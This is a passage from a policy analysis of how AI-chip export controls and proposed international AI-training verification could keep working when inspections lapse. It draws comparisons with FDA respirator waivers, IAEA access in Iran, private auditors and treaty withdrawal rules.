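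The FDA's May letter also added a formal process for removing products from the list. FDA's *Revoked EUAs for Non-NIOSH-Approved Disposable Filtering Facepiece Respirators* adds that NIOSH could take random samples from any shipment of respirators from China. The October change ended all three grounds for admitting a new model, according to the FDA.

The comparison with chips holds for the paperwork, since a seller's laboratory report and an end-user statement both come from someone who wants the sale to go through. The FDA found its mistake in under five weeks because somebody else kept testing the actual product. BIS could likewise relax its document checks temporarily at less risk if it continued some inspections.

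But an inspector can test at the border whether a mask works. Testing an H100 there only shows that it is an H100, when BIS needs to know who will be using it next year. Hospitals can also throw away a bad mask, whereas a diverted chip may run for years. And the case for speed was much stronger in 2020, because nurses were treating infectious patients, while most chip buyers who have to wait a month lose only money.

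### Nuclear inspectors in the pandemic and in Iran

The IAEA kept inspecting nuclear sites through 2020. It chartered aircraft for the first time, and inspectors quarantined at both ends of a trip. This worked because countries still let the inspectors in.

In February 2021, by contrast, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held on to the footage and promised to hand it over if the United States lifted sanctions. Iran never handed it over, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges and some materials, meaning it no longer had the unbroken record it needed to work out current stocks from earlier ones.

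The International Atomic Energy Agency lost more of its access in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Without access, it could not confirm where the material was.

The two episodes suggest that a willing host matters more than open borders, which fits BIS's experience in China. They also suggest that a promise to inspect records later gives little assurance if the inspected party keeps them. A data centre's camera footage and usage logs would be safer with a third party, perhaps encrypted so that nobody can read them until both sides agree.

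Chips are easier to account for than uranium because each one can be identified individually. If inspectors return after a year and find every chip in place, they know that none is missing at that moment, but they don't know what the chips computed while the inspectors were away. A finished model is also harder to find than the enriched uranium that centrifuges produce, because it fits on a few hard drives.

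The IAEA also has a legal right to inspect under agreements that states have signed, while BIS needs a foreign ministry's permission. BIS's main leverage is that it can refuse to license the next shipment, which the IAEA cannot do.

### Private auditors

People who already live nearby could keep inspecting when US officials can't travel. Grunewald proposes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of AI chips hire private firms to make random visits and report signs of diversion. BIS would accredit the firms, approve their audit plans and penalise any that didn't carry them out. Candidates include the big accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS. A single BIS officer now covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

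The estimated cost is low. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip and roughly $3,000 per inspection. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and 6 to 14 people to run it.

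These figures seem to depend on most chips being in large data centres. If visits come at random times, a site needs an average of three every six months to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one visit in that period. By a rough calculation, 420 visits in six months would cover 140 sites at that rate, so a million chips would have to average about 7,000 per site. Chips scattered among small companies would cost more to inspect. The estimate also assumes that visitors would notice missing chips, which replicas like those in the Super Micro case are meant to prevent.

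Auditors could also save honest exporters time. BIS could let certain shipments go without a licence if the importer had hired an approved auditor. The exporter would avoid a licensing wait that averaged 62 days in 2025, in return for inspections after shipment. In a real emergency, that would often be better than stopping every shipment or waiving the checks.

The obvious objection is that the importer pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client by finding that its chips are gone. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand had its suppliers' factories audited, and found that the brand's own employees did better audits and recorded more violations. In the chip scheme, the importer, like the factory, is the one being audited. The study covers only one company in a very different industry,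 but it counts against letting importers choose their auditors.

BIS could choose the auditor from the approved list and have the importer pay. That would remove much of the conflict of interest. It would also weaken competition among auditors, which is supposed to keep the price down and encourage better methods, though at $2.50 a chip importers could afford to pay more.

Honest auditors can also fail. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that an audit is only as reliable as the information that goes into it. An end-use certificate is the buyer's own statement, and a buyer who plans to divert goods won't admit it there. An auditor who only reads files will therefore catch careless exporters and few others. In a lockdown, when visits stop, auditors would be tempted to review only the files and count that as a full audit.

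Exporters can avoid scrutiny in audits of know-your-customer checks by not reporting a large customer. As a partial remedy, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a BIS computer system compare exporters' reports with licences and shipping records and flag any customer left out. The system could run without inspectors, but it would only find customers whose shipments someone had declared truthfully.

Even a perfect network of auditors would help little during a shutdown if nobody at BIS read and acted on its reports for six weeks. It would not help at all in a country that barred the auditors.

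### Protecting the money

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its work. GAO reports that some members of Congress have also questioned whether BIS can keep up. Morrison Foerster adds that approving more chip sales creates more work for whoever has to monitor the conditions on each licence.

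To protect enforcement during a shutdown, Congress would have to approve money for several years at a time or set up a reserve that BIS could use only when its normal funding lapsed. A larger annual budget wouldn't be enough, because even $450 million a year stops on 1 October if Congress hasn't renewed it.

Another source of funding is the 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the United States to certain export customers. It would raise $450 million from $1.8 billion of chips, or about 72,000 at $25,000 each. But an enforcement office funded by those sales would have a reason to approve them. Giving the office a fixed sum from the tariff would avoid that, as long as the sum didn't depend on how many licences BIS granted.

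Lawmakers may also dislike protected money because they use the yearly budget to control agencies. A small reserve for enforcement staff would barely reduce that control, but it might also achieve little, since BIS planned to keep its enforcement office open in the 2025 shutdown anyway. A reserve would make more difference to the licensing staff, whose work mostly stopped.

### When a host blocks the check

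BIS's 60-day rule is the main example of an automatic consequence, and checks in China increased after BIS introduced it. The rule costs very little to run, and it doesn't require anyone to prove diversion, which is nearly impossible for an inspector who can't get in.

BIS staff have to apply these consequences themselves, and sometimes they haven't. BIS has no plans to add reminders to its current case-tracking system because it intends to replace that system, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. A system that automatically restricted the company on a set date, unless an official intervened, would rely less on staff remembering to act.

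Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU to inspect certain AI systems, and national police can help if the company resists. The office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover until it allows the inspection. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that could be nearly €1.4 million a day. These powers cover, among others, AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. They don't extend to sites outside the EU, such as a warehouse in Malaysia, where a US agency couldn't send the police either.

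The strongest objection to punishing companies for blocked checks is that the company may have done nothing wrong. Its government may have refused the visit, or a war may have closed the airport. A rule could allow for this by stopping the countdown to a penalty if the company accepts a substitute, such as giving a video walkthrough of the data centre or sending a random sample of chips to the nearest consulate. If the company refuses those as well, the closed airport is a weak excuse for the missed check.

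Punishing companies whose governments forbid every substitute for inspection is unfair, but without punishment a government could protect a smuggler by banning inspections. Retaliation is the harder problem. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule to get rare earth minerals, and a penalty will deter foreign governments less if a president can trade it away in a negotiation.

### Exemptions that end, and checks afterwards

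A rule could require whoever grants an exemption to set an end date, after which the normal requirements return automatically. This takes little effort, but it only works if the date is hard to change. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule had an end date, and BIS moved it. A stricter version could limit each exemption to 60 days and require a published reason for every renewal.

Emergencies don't end on schedule, so officials might renew a waiver automatically or let it lapse when people still need it. Requiring them to give a reason won't prevent that, but it would give lawmakers and courts something to examine. Narrowing exemptions in stages may also help. The FDA ended one way of getting onto its respirator list in May 2020 and closed the list to new models in October, but kept the models already on it.

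Back-checks are inspections, done after the emergency, of whatever went ahead during it. They need a record of what moved. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal that exporters notify BIS within a month of starting any transaction that moves more than 100 controlled items to a foreign location or transfers their ownership to a foreign company. BIS would keep the reports in a database. The controlled items include computers that contain restricted chips, so 100 items could mean 100 servers, or 800 chips if each server held eight, which is more than the November 2026 threshold for rented H100s. A limit based on computing power would be better than one based on the number of items.

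The data centre also has to keep its own records. The EU's AI Office can order a company to retain documents, and BIS could require the same as a condition of any emergency licence.

The bigger difficulty is finding time for the missed checks. If inspectors miss six weeks of visits and then work 10 per cent faster, they need 60 weeks to catch up, even if nothing else goes wrong. They would do better to check a random sample of what went ahead unchecked, plus the buyers they already had doubts about. Checking a few dozen chips would be enough to show whether a large share of a shipment was missing.

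A check done after a waiver can come too late to prevent harm. It still deters any buyer who wants to order again, and officials may learn from it whether the waiver was a mistake. But it does little to deter a front company that plans to disappear after one big order, so it seems better to finish the check before sending a large shipment to a first-time buyer.

### If a country withdraws from an AI agreement

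Governments may one day agree to limit the training of very large models and inspect each other's data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China, for example, could check that the other was keeping such an agreement. Inspectors would locate the chips, rule out sites that couldn't support a large training run and look for evidence that the remaining sites weren't running one. Each data centre's operator would log the work its chips did and try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a training run over the limit.

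Most of the proposed technical methods still need years of research, but physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A crisis that shuts inspectors out would remove this substitute, so an agreement made before the technology is ready would be most fragile when the two sides trusted each other least.

The time a country needs to break the limit unseen depends on how many chips it has:

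Longest safe gap = permitted operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each chip)

With a limit of 10^26 operations and H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it works out like this:

| Chips out of the inspectors' sight | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 290 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 days |

Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together on a single model, so barring inspectors from 20 such sites could have much the same effect as barring them from one huge site. Slow connections between the sites would slow the work somewhat.

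The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country to give three months' notice before leaving. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period. If they stopped on the first day, a country with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit three times before it formally left.

A stricter agreement could require the largest clusters to stop whenever inspectors lost access. No government would readily accept that, since a rival could cause a shutdown by withdrawing its own inspectors or inventing a dispute about their visas. Using inspectors from a neutral body would reduce the risk, and so would stopping only large training runs while letting the chips keep processing users' requests.

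Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could restrict the training of large models. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be enough to send text to users but not to train a large model across many groups. These limits would keep working after inspectors left, until somebody removed them. Removing them would take time, so inspections could safely stop for longer, and returning inspectors could look for broken seals.

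They could also rerun a sample of the logged work to check whether the log was accurate. This would require a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

No one has estimated what all this would cost, but the political difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle than the expense. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement badly enough. They also concede that an agreement may be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and strong security keep frontier development inside the United States. However, that alternative depends on the same chip checks that lapse in a crisis.

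Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. An engineer who knows about a secret training run can still report it after inspectors have left and cameras have stopped working, but a government that has just expelled inspectors can make it very dangerous for that engineer to talk.
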